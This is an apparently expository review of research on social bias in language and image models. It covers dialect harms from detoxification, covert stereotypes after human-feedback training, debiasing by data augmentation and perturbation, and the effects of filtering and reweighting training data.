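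- fine-tuning on online comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal states as it writes
- GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model trained on toxicity data
- generating ten continuations and keeping the one that a classifier rates least toxic

The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on harmless tweets. Some were in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, and others said the same things in more standard English. A third set mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

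Perplexity rose on all the tweets, but by a larger factor on those in the dialect and those that mentioned identities. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on the standard tweets and 4.3 on the identity mentions. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the dialect as on standard English. With GeDi at high strength, it was about 400 times as high.

Those figures come from methods that steer the model during generation, so they don't measure the harm from fine-tuning. The human ratings cover all four methods. Crowdworkers read the first half of a tweet and chose between a continuation by the original GPT-2 and one by a detoxified version. The fine-tuned model was the only detoxified version they didn't rate as less fluent than the original overall. However, its continuations, like those of the others, tended to change the subject when the tweet was in African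 American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for offensive language, and many toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. Fine-tuning on the comments labelled non-toxic therefore teaches the model to avoid the dialect and the identity words along with the abuse. Steed and colleagues' toxicity classifier had also learned a false association between identity words and toxicity. A developer who used the same labels to filter pretraining data could lose the same kinds of text.

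#### Reward models and newer language models

Later work found a related problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to convert them into African American English. They tested 17 reward models on both versions. On average, the models identified the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

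Small changes in grammar could reverse a reward model's judgement about safety. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the question was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American English. A language model trained on these scores would probably learn to reply in standard English, though Mire and colleagues didn't train one. Users might not object. In a study the researchers cite, speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

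The rules used to convert texts into African American English may explain part of the result. Speakers had judged the rules accurate, but they rated texts converted with some of them only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model may give any odd-sounding text a lower score. In 2,365 pairs written by people, nine reward models favoured the African American English version and six favoured the standard one. These pairs are a less realistic test because they had no prompts, but the results don't support the claim that reward models generally score the dialect lower.

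*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that, after a passage in African American English, all six recent language models tested had lower perplexity on a continuation in standard English than on one in the dialect. Results varied more when the models had to choose between two continuations of such a passage. Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63% of the time. These comparisons don't show whether post-training created any preference for standard English or the models already had it because the dialect was scarce in their pretraining data.

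### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

A model may pass a bias test because training removed a stereotype or because it only taught the model not to state it. Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) noted in *ROBBIE* that nobody fully knew whether training on human feedback removed biases or only hid them. One way to find out is to use both a direct test, which names a group, and an indirect test, which suggests the group without naming it. Scores on both should improve if training has removed the stereotype, so if only the direct score improves, at least part of the stereotype may remain.

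Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect as the indirect signal. They call their method matched guise probing, after experiments in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. It works as follows:

1. Take tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One set has 2,019 pairs with matching meanings, and another has 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect.
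2. Insert each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word.
4. Compare the probabilities for the two dialects. The prompt never mentions race, so the model can infer it only from the tweet.

The adjectives come from a series of studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to choose words describing ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues scored the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). They compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did:

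| How the prompt signals the group | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Uses the dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The associations became much more positive when the prompt named the group, but the small change for dialect could have been due to chance. Human feedback did widen the gap between the two, as the paper's abstract says, but it did so by improving the associations for the named group. The strength of the dialect stereotypes did not change significantly either.

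Each figure in this comparison comes from nine prompts, so a moderate improvement for dialect could have gone undetected. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are successive models and may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

The stereotypes might instead reflect a bias against any non-standard writing, whatever the writer's race. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Appalachian English and with texts containing random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors was enough to explain the stereotypes.

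The stereotypes also affected simulated decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models returned a conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In murder cases, they returned a death sentence rather than life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These rates combine models trained with and without human feedback, so they show how much the bias could matter but not how the feedback changed it.

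Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Their result therefore shows that fine-tuning aimed at other problems left the bias in place, not that fine-tuning can't remove it. Developers who filter pretraining data for openly racist text might miss this bias for the same reason.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) warns that directly training a model to give equal scores to tweets in both dialects may produce only superficial alignment. A convincing test of this training would have to use decisions and kinds of text that it didn't cover.

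#### Stated identity and refusals

The effects of safety training may also depend on the words a user chooses. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics to Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They changed only the introduction, which either stated the user's identity or signalled it through dialect. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man. Refusals fell almost to zero when the introduction was in African American English and didn't mention race, but the answers were more negative, particularly on politics and religion.

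Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training is too sensitive to explicit identity words. That fits the pattern in GPT-3.5, but their design doesn't rule out other explanations. They used only one introduction for each dialect, and the African American English one begins "Yo, I'ma need some help", so the models may have responded to its casual tone. They also didn't test the base models, so they can't show whether the difference arose in post-training.

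### "Black" as a race and as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing the base and post-trained versions of the same model, Llama 3 70B. Their 9,232 prompts tested how the model associated the words "black" and "white" with negative traits, guilt and weapons. Direct prompts asked how much the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Indirect prompts asked the model to pair the words itself.

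| Type of prompt | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the stereotype (0% is ideal) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect: pairs "black" with the negative word (50% is neutral) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training almost eliminated the stereotype from the direct answers but made the indirect answers much more one-sided. The two versions share their pretraining, so post-training must have caused these changes, though the comparison doesn't show which part of it did.

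Sun and colleagues suspected that the post-trained model was treating "black" as a colour. They looked for evidence in the smaller Llama 3 8B with a form of activation patching, the method that Yahia and colleagues used to trace stereotypes. They saved the model's activations for "black" and "white" in the pairing prompts, then inserted them into a separate question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their race-blind score is

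r = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

where ΔP is the average change in the probability of each answer. A positive score means that the inserted activations push the model towards "colour".

| Words in the pairing prompt | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, labelled as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |

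In the post-trained model, the plain words had almost the same effect as words labelled as colours, but names pushed the model strongly towards race. The three cases hardly differed in the base model. Sun and colleagues infer that post-training taught the model to avoid stereotypes when it represents something as race, and that "black" in a list of words no longer triggers that avoidance.

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training barely changed how three smaller models represented groups. This result and Sun and colleagues' can both be right, because the change Sun and colleagues describe appears when a word is ambiguous, and a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" names its group explicitly.

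Their explanation also weakens the claim that the model has a hidden racial bias. If the model treats "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with "guilty" because English often uses black to symbolise bad things. The researchers count any answer that a reader could plausibly take as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging output, but it reveals less about the model's associations with Black people. When the prompts used names instead, the post-trained 70B model gave the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%. Hofmann and colleagues' results are better evidence of a concealed racial stereotype, because a dialect can't be mistaken for a colour.

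#### Fine-tuning as a repair

Sun and colleagues then tried to make the post-trained 8B model more aware of race. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the rate of stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning worked better. They used LoRA with 431 examples, each a question that used "black" and "white" ambiguously and an answer that treated them as races:

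| | Before | Layers 1–20 | Layers 21–32 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped pairings (50% is neutral) | 97.3% | 42.3% | 58.7% | – |
| Stereotyped answers to direct questions | 61.1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.5% |
| Biased answers on BBQ race questions | 46.5% | 26.4% | 40.7% | 31.1% |
| Replies with no clear answer | 0.7% | 3.7% | 17.4% | 16.8% |

Training the early layers brought the pairings near neutral and reduced bias on the other two tests with little loss of usefulness. Training the later layers, or all of them, made the model evade about one question in six, even when the prompt contained enough information to answer. The model can't name a group when it evades, so evasion may account for some of the apparent improvement in those versions. Results on the pairing test were also unstable when all layers were trained.

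The repair shows that fine-tuning can do more than hide a bias, since a few hundred well-chosen examples changed the indirect answers too. But the result is narrow because the researchers didn't test the repair on a model that already passed the direct test. Before the repair, the 8B model gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The researchers also warn that strengthening associations with race may have side effects they didn't measure. A model that treats every "black" and "white" as racial could give strange answers about photography or chess.

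### Corrections after further training

Companies often fine-tune a model that another developer has already corrected. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* gives figures for how much of the correction survives. Its authors worked with RoBERTa classifiers, and one of their methods discourages a hate speech detector from relying on words that name a group. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

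L = ℓ + α Σ φ(w, x)²

Here ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, φ(w, x) is how much the prediction for text x changes when the researchers remove the group word w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They used the penalty only in the first of two rounds of fine-tuning.

To measure bias, they compared false-positive rates (FPR), the rates at which the detector labels harmless sentences as hate speech:

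Bias = Σ | FPR for group z − overall FPR |, summed over all groups z

The table shows results on 77,000 template sentences that mention various groups. Lower scores mean less bias. The training data came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Training data | One round, no penalty | Two rounds, no penalty | Penalty in first round only | One round, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
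| Gab, then other posts from Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The third and fourth columns of the table are the fair comparison, since both involve two rounds of training. When both rounds used posts from Gab, the penalty lowered bias from 17.7 to 10.0, a clear effect that lasted through the second round. When the data changed, the differences were only 1.8 and 1.4 points, smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over a single round came from the extra training. In every case, a penalty in the final round worked much better than one applied earlier.

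Correcting several biases at once was less reliable. In one experiment, the researchers combined the Stormfront data with tweets to reduce bias about both group names and dialect. After further training on Gab, bias about group names was 12.3 with one version of the method and 21.3 with another, compared with 12.4 when neither round of training included a correction. A different combination of datasets gave better results, so developers can't assume that two corrections will work together.

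Freezing the corrected parameters to protect them before the second round had mixed effects. For the model trained on Stormfront and then Gab, freezing lowered bias from 12.2 to 7.8, but it also lowered F1, a measure of accuracy on the task, from 49.9 to 45.4. With the datasets in the opposite order, freezing raised bias from 6.9 to 8.2 and lowered F1 from 56.4 to 47.3. The researchers suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so it relies on simple, misleading cues.

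These are small classifiers, and the results may not carry over to models that generate text. The results also don't show that a correction made in pretraining would last longer. Steed and colleagues corrected models before fine-tuning them, and the models became biased again.

Later training can weaken a bias correction even when the new data contain no visible stereotypes. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that fine-tuning on innocuous-looking text generated by another model could raise bias scores in three families of post-trained models. Reading the examples may not reveal the problem, so developers who train on synthetic text need to repeat their bias tests on the finished model.

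## Does changing the pretraining data reduce bias?

Models pretrained on text with a more balanced mix of groups usually get better bias scores than models pretrained on the original text, and they lose little or no ability. The improvement is most consistent for gender. There is little evidence that a correction made in pretraining lasts longer than one made afterwards, though researchers often assume it does. Nearly all of these experiments used small models that fill in masked words.

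### Swapping the words for a group

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) takes each sentence that names a group and adds a copy that names a different group. It makes the swaps using a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "husband" and "wife". *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives the example of adding "She is a doctor" to a corpus that contains "He is a doctor".

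Suppose 90 sentences in a corpus link "he" with "engineer" and 10 link "she" with it. CDA adds 90 sentences with "she" and 10 with "he", which makes 100 of each. It balances "nurse" and every other occupation in the same way. CDA therefore removes association bias for the words on the list, and also representation bias if the target is an equal split.

The original sentences have to stay in the corpus. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) also tried training finished models further on only the swapped sentences, which in this example would be 10 with "he" and 90 with "she". This changed the models more, but it sometimes reversed the link between gender and occupation instead of removing it.

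CDA also misses any word that is not on the list, and many lists leave out names. Webster and colleagues gave BERT sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college" and counted the words that appeared in its top three completions significantly more often for one gender. After CDA, the average count fell from 1.0 to 0.1 for sentences with nouns such as "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for sentences with names.

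In a second experiment, the researchers also swapped names, but only those beginning with A to M. When the gender of the new name was random, the count for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. For names beginning with N to Z, which were not swapped, it also fell, but by less, from 2.5 to 2.0.

Other swaps produce false or odd sentences. "She was pregnant with her second child" becomes "He was pregnant with his second child", which weakens a true association along with the stereotypes. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) kept sentences in which the gender changes but the body terms do not, partly to include transgender people. They note that such sentences are rare in their data, and acknowledge that their method weakens every association with a group, harmful or not. Swapping pronouns only in documents that mention particular occupations can limit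 the damage. *Rewriting History* (2025) does this to study where gender bias in pronoun resolution comes from.

Swapping gendered words can also falsify historical facts. A word list can turn Queen Victoria into "King Victoria", and a more careful rewrite turns her into "King Victor", who never existed. Swaps can be ungrammatical too, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". One rule-based tool that Qian and colleagues tested changed "kiss her friends cheek" to "kiss him friends cheek".

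Swapping words for race and religion is harder than swapping words for gender. The word lists are shorter, and more of the words, such as "black", have a second meaning. With three or more groups, the program also has to avoid changing two groups to the same one, for example by replacing both "Christian" and "Muslim" with "Jewish" in a sentence that contrasts them. Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned BERT on swapped Wikipedia text in four ways. All four moved its CrowS-Pairs score for religion further from the neutral score of 50, from 62.9 to between 65.3 and 83.1. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method by Zayed and colleagues that scores each swapped pair by its contribution to fairness and discards the ones that help least.

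### Rewriting the corpus with a trained model

Demographic perturbation replaces the word list with a language model trained to rewrite passages. Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers to produce 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages, then fine-tuned a model with 406 million parameters on them. This model, the perturber, takes a passage, one word in it that marks a group, and a new group. It changes that word and everything that depends on it, including pronouns and names later in the passage. It covers three gender categories, six racial or ethnic categories and five age ranges.

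The rewritten passage replaces the original, so the corpus stays the same size. Qian and colleagues applied the perturber to RoBERTa's training data, choosing one group word and one new group at random in each stretch of 256 tokens. They then pretrained FairBERTa, a model with RoBERTa's architecture, from scratch on the rewritten data. They trained one version on the full 160 GB corpus and another on a 16 GB subset.

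| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender (lower is better) | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Word association tests showing bias (lower is better) | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (50 is neutral) | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
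| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |

HolisticBias puts many descriptions of people into the same sentences and measures how often the model treats two descriptions differently. FairBERTa did better on gender on every test at both model sizes, but the results for race and age were mixed. The researchers suggest that age is difficult because people express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

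The comparison at 16 GB is fairer because Qian and colleagues trained both of those models themselves, whereas the 160 GB RoBERTa is the version its developers released in 2019. Each figure also comes from a single pretraining run. Among the ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 4 points, more than the difference between RoBERTa and FairBERTa on gender at either size. The large change for age at 16 GB amounts to 11 of 87 sentence pairs. The drop in HolisticBias gender scores from 36.1 to 19.9 is harder to attribute to chance, but the drop was much smaller with the full corpus.

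FairBERTa was no less accurate than RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning on six language tasks. It averaged 83.3 with 16 GB of pretraining data and 84.7 with 160 GB, compared with 83.3 and 84.3 for RoBERTa.

### Perturbed pretraining, perturbed fine-tuning, or both

Qian and colleagues also used the perturber on the fine-tuning data for each task, which gives four combinations of ordinary and perturbed training. They compared them with a measure called the fairscore:

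Fairscore = number of test items whose predicted label changes after perturbation / number of test items

If a classifier calls a restaurant review positive when the owner is Sue and negative when the owner is Yitong, that item counts against it. These are the averages over five tasks, as percentages, and lower is better:

| Pretraining data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Perturbed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
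| 16 GB, ordinary | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| 16 GB, perturbed | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| 160 GB, ordinary | 4.66 | 3.23 |
| 160 GB, perturbed | 3.57 | 3.19 |

Perturbing the data at either stage made the predictions more stable, and fine-tuning alone did slightly more than pretraining alone at both corpus sizes. Qian and colleagues describe the two effects as additive, which holds for the smaller corpus. There, using both lowered the score by 1.36 points, compared with 0.50 for pretraining alone and 0.67 for fine-tuning alone. With the full corpus, perturbed pretraining lowered the score by only 0.04 points when the fine-tuning data were also perturbed, but by 1.09 points when they were ordinary, as they would be if a developer released a model for others to adapt.

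Perturbed fine-tuning lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points, while perturbed pretraining did not lower it.

However, the same perturber produced both the training data and the test, so a model may have scored as fairer only because it learned to ignore the perturber's typical phrasing. The effect also varied between tasks, which the averages don't show. Perturbed fine-tuning cut the score by 40% to 58% when the task was recognising duplicate questions, but never lowered it when the task was judging whether one sentence implies another.

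### Seven versions of a small corpus

Pretraining costs so much that few researchers have repeated this work. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) made it affordable by using a BERT-like model that learns from about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, speech to children and Wikipedia. They pretrained it on seven versions of that corpus. Their bias score averages CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and their performance score averages three tests of grammar and basic knowledge of the world. They present most results as graphs, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their exact size.

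| Version of the corpus | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rises early, then levels off | Improves gradually |
| Gender swapping (CDA), which adds 59% more sentences | Clearly lower | Slower at first, close to the original by the end |
| Control: the same number of random sentences duplicated | Slightly lower | Same loss as with CDA |
| Toxic sentences removed | Much lower | Slightly worse |
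| Control: the same number of non-toxic sentences removed | Fell less than with toxic sentences removed | Same loss as with toxic sentences removed |
| Toxic sentences rewritten by a language model | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Demographic perturbation | Lower than with CDA | Better |

The controls matter because a change to the corpus can lower a bias score by making the model worse. Across 16 standard language models, Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between performance and bias, so weaker models tend to look fairer. CDA could have this effect because it makes the corpus longer. All the models trained for 140,000 steps, enough for 20 passes through the original text but only about 12 or 13 through the augmented text. The duplicated corpus, which has the same disadvantage but isn't balanced, caused the same loss of performance with only a small reduction in bias,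 so most of CDA's effect on bias came from the swaps. In Görge and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, the control produced most of the apparent gain on several tests.

The second control tests toxicity in the same way. Automatic classifiers labelled about 3.4% of the sentences toxic or hateful, and removing them lowered bias more than removing an equal number of harmless sentences. This is good evidence that the choice of sentences mattered, but it doesn't fully isolate toxicity, because toxic sentences may mention women or minorities more often than random ones do. A control that removed harmless sentences about the same groups would separate the two explanations. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that toxicity filters can also remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect.

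Rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias less than removing them, which surprised Trhlik and colleagues. They had Llama 3.3 70B reword each sentence without changing its meaning, and they suspect that it brought its own style and biases into the corpus. Another possible explanation is that keeping the meaning also kept the stereotypes. If a sentence insults women's ability to drive, a polite version still says that women drive badly, and the words for the group and the trait still occur together, whereas removal deletes both the insult and the stereotype. The researchers did not test either explanation. Having Llama reword an equal number of harmless sentences would show how much of the result comes from Llama's style.

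Perturbation reduced bias more than CDA and also improved performance. The researchers used Qian and colleagues' perturber, which changed gender in 79% of the 128-token chunks and race in 6%. They did not change age because doing so produced more errors. They suggest that the perturber may have fixed badly written sentences, which would explain the better performance. The perturbation experiment had no control of its own, such as a corpus that a model had paraphrased without changing any groups.

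The researchers repeated the CDA run with four random seeds and got similar curves. They did not report repeats for the other versions. Averaging the two benchmarks could also hide disagreement between them, which Yahia and colleagues often found when they compared pretraining corpora.

To show that the small model is a good stand-in for BERT, Trhlik and colleagues applied several debiasing methods to both and found a correlation of 0.98 between the resulting changes in bias and performance. But the methods all acted on models that were already pretrained, so the match is only indirect evidence that the two would respond alike to changes in the corpus. The statistic is also a canonical correlation, which weights bias and performance to maximize the agreement between the two models. This tends to give high values when only a few methods are compared.

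### Do corrections made in pretraining last?

Trhlik and colleagues write that methods applied before or during pretraining "yield more stable debiasing" than later ones, though at a higher cost. They cite two works for this. In one, Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned finished models and tested no change to pretraining, so their study supports the point about cost but not the one about stability. Trhlik and colleagues' own experiments don't establish stability either, because they did not fine-tune their seven models for a new task and measure the bias again.

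Webster and colleagues did. They pretrained BERT on a corpus with gender swaps, fine-tuned it on ordinary task data, and compared it with the BERT that Google had released. They also tried a higher rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model's calculations during training so that it relies less on any single connection. They used three tests:

- Sentence similarity. The model rates how similar "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". The bias score is the correlation between the difference in the two ratings and women's share of the occupation in US labour statistics.
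- Biographies. The task is the one that Steed and colleagues gave RoBERTa, and the score shows how closely the accuracy gap between women and men follows the gender mix of each occupation.
- Pronoun resolution. The model decides whether "she" refers to, say, the nurse or the patient. The score is the correlation between its tendency to link "she" to an occupation and women's share of that occupation.

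On all three, 0 means no link between gender and occupation.

| Test | Released BERT | Gender swaps | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Pronoun resolution | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The similarity test is the best evidence that a correction can last. Webster and colleagues tracked the score during fine-tuning and found that the task data brought gender associations back, but less so in the corrected models. With gender swaps, the score was 0.06, far below the uncorrected model's 0.56, although it varied a lot between fine-tuning runs (a standard deviation of 0.21). Accuracy stayed at 0.89. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, showed a similar drop, from 0.64 to 0.20.

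Neither method reduced bias on the biographies. Webster and colleagues warn that the dataset contains labelling errors, but Steed and colleagues also found no reduction on biographies when they reduced RoBERTa's bias in other ways before fine-tuning. The similarity test depends on "man" and "woman", the kind of words that CDA swaps, while a biography can reveal gender through a name or a turn of phrase. The biographies also provide far more fine-tuning data from which the model can relearn the bias.

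The pronoun test provides little evidence about whether the correction survives fine-tuning. The researchers froze BERT's parameters and trained only a small classifier on top, so this training could not undo the correction. *Measuring Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained NLP Models* (Webster, 2020), Google's summary of the study, uses this test to illustrate its statement that dropout reduces gender associations "even after fine-tuning".

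Webster and colleagues had no controls equivalent to those of Trhlik and colleagues. They did not retrain BERT on unswapped text, so some of the difference may come from the new pretraining run rather than the swapped text.

The dropout results also weaken the case for intervening from the start. The researchers took the released BERT, which had already learned its associations over a million training steps, and trained it with added dropout for another 100,000. They did much the same with ALBERT, and its similarity score after fine-tuning fell from 0.64 to 0.51 with almost no loss of accuracy. In BERT, the higher dropout rate lowered accuracy on pronoun resolution from 0.93 to 0.88.

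Qian and colleagues' results agree with those of the similarity test, since FairBERTa had a better fairscore than RoBERTa even after ordinary fine-tuning. Corrections made in pretraining can therefore survive fine-tuning, at least in part. But *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* found that corrections made by fine-tuning can also partly survive further fine-tuning. None of these studies shows which corrections last longer, because none made the same correction at each stage and compared the two models after the same later training.

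### From masked models to generators

BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and Trhlik and colleagues' small model all fill in masked words rather than write answers, and none of them went through a chatbot's post-training. Trhlik and colleagues say such models can't stand in for large language models that write from left to right, and recommend testing any promising method on larger models before relying on it. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) still applies CDA to BERT-type models, by continuing their pretraining on news sentences.

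A correction to the pretraining data may carry over to generative models. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* found that a model's pretrained gender bias stays when people adapt it by prompting alone, so a reduction in that bias might stay too. The reduction is less certain to survive post-training. Most of the bias results here are likelihood scores, which a balanced corpus could improve without changing whom a finished chatbot recommends for a job.

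All of these experiments were in English, where swapping gender mostly means changing pronouns, names and a few nouns. In Italian, the word for a teacher is "maestro" for a man and "maestra" for a woman, so a swap also has to change ordinary nouns and the articles and adjectives that agree with them. Qian and colleagues leave languages with more grammatical gender to future work.

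## What is lost when pretraining data are filtered?

Filters that remove sexual, violent or toxic material from pretraining data tend to remove more images and mentions of women than of men. OpenAI found that this made an image generator more biased. In samples of web text, filtering changes the overall gender balance much less. Filtering may also make a model harder to correct later, because the model has seen fewer examples of what to avoid. The evidence for this comes from toxic language rather than stereotypes, and an experiment on medical text partly contradicts it.

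### DALL·E 2's image filters

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered graphic violence and sexual content from the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It trained classifiers for these categories, starting with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each, and had people label more images that were hard to classify. It then set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this meant removing many harmless ones. OpenAI reasoned that it could always add new capabilities to a model by fine-tuning, whereas removing something the model had already learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate the company's content policy.

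To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered dataset. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended, but was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

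OpenAI suggests two reasons why filtering removed more images of women than of men. Even if a dataset contains as many women as men, it may show women more often in sexualised contexts, so an accurate filter for sexual content would still remove more of them. The classifiers may also be biased and flag harmless pictures of women. A count of words in the captions confirmed the imbalance. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

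Those two figures seem too small to explain the change in "a ceo". If 100 captions mention a woman and 100 mention a man, the filters leave 86 and 94, so women's share falls only from 50% to 48%. The filters may have removed a larger share of the women in business settings, or the model may have amplified a small change in its data, as Thaler and colleagues' base model did with the gender imbalance in its corpus. OpenAI did not publish a count of the men and women in the generated images, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

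### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI kept the filters and corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset with equal numbers of each. If there were 100 of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain, so dogs make up a third of the dataset instead of half. Doubling the training loss for every dog image has the same effect as showing each dog twice, which restores the balance.

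In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which kinds of image the filters have made scarcer. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on images drawn equally from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, to predict which dataset an image came from. The weight for an image is

w(image) = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a 0.8 probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Because the classifier sees equally many images from each dataset, this ratio estimates the share of such images in the unfiltered data divided by their share in the filtered data. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so their weight is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. The weight for cats is (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. A dog therefore counts twice as much as a cat, which matches the simpler calculation.

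The classifier has to be fairly crude, because one that learned the filters' exact rule would give every image that passed the same weight. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model so that it would pick up only broad categories. The method needs no demographic labels, unlike the distribution matching that Shen and colleagues used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion.

OpenAI tested the new weights by using them to fine-tune the model trained on filtered data. On the prompts where OpenAI had found bias, the fine-tuned model behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning therefore reversed at least some of the bias that filtering had caused, though OpenAI gives no figures for the images.

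For the captions, the post reports that the new weights shrank the reductions for the two words to 1% and −1% (a slight increase). It is unclear which figure belongs to which word, because the post reverses the order of "man" and "woman" when it repeats the original figures.

The repair aimed only to undo the bias that the filters had added. OpenAI left the original dataset's bias to separate work, so even a perfectly repaired model would draw more male than female CEOs. Reweighting also can't restore the variety lost to filtering, as in the first section's example of women doctors.

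### Removing duplicates

OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images to stop DALL·E 2 from reproducing its training data. Deduplication cut almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the content filters did, and human raters slightly preferred the resulting model. OpenAI did not report whether it changed the demographic balance.

Slyman, Lee and colleagues, in *FairDeDup* (2024), studied this in CLIP models, which are not generators. They trained one model on LAION-400M, a large web dataset, and two others on versions from which they had removed half the images as near-duplicates. For the first of these, they used an existing method, SemDeDup, which works as follows:

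1. Convert each image into an embedding, and group similar images into 50,000 clusters.
2. Within each cluster, find sets of images whose embeddings are nearly the same.
3. From each set, keep only the image furthest from the centre of the cluster.

Their own method, FairDeDup, changes the last step by keeping the image that best matches the demographic group least represented so far in that cluster. They defined the groups with 110 short descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity.

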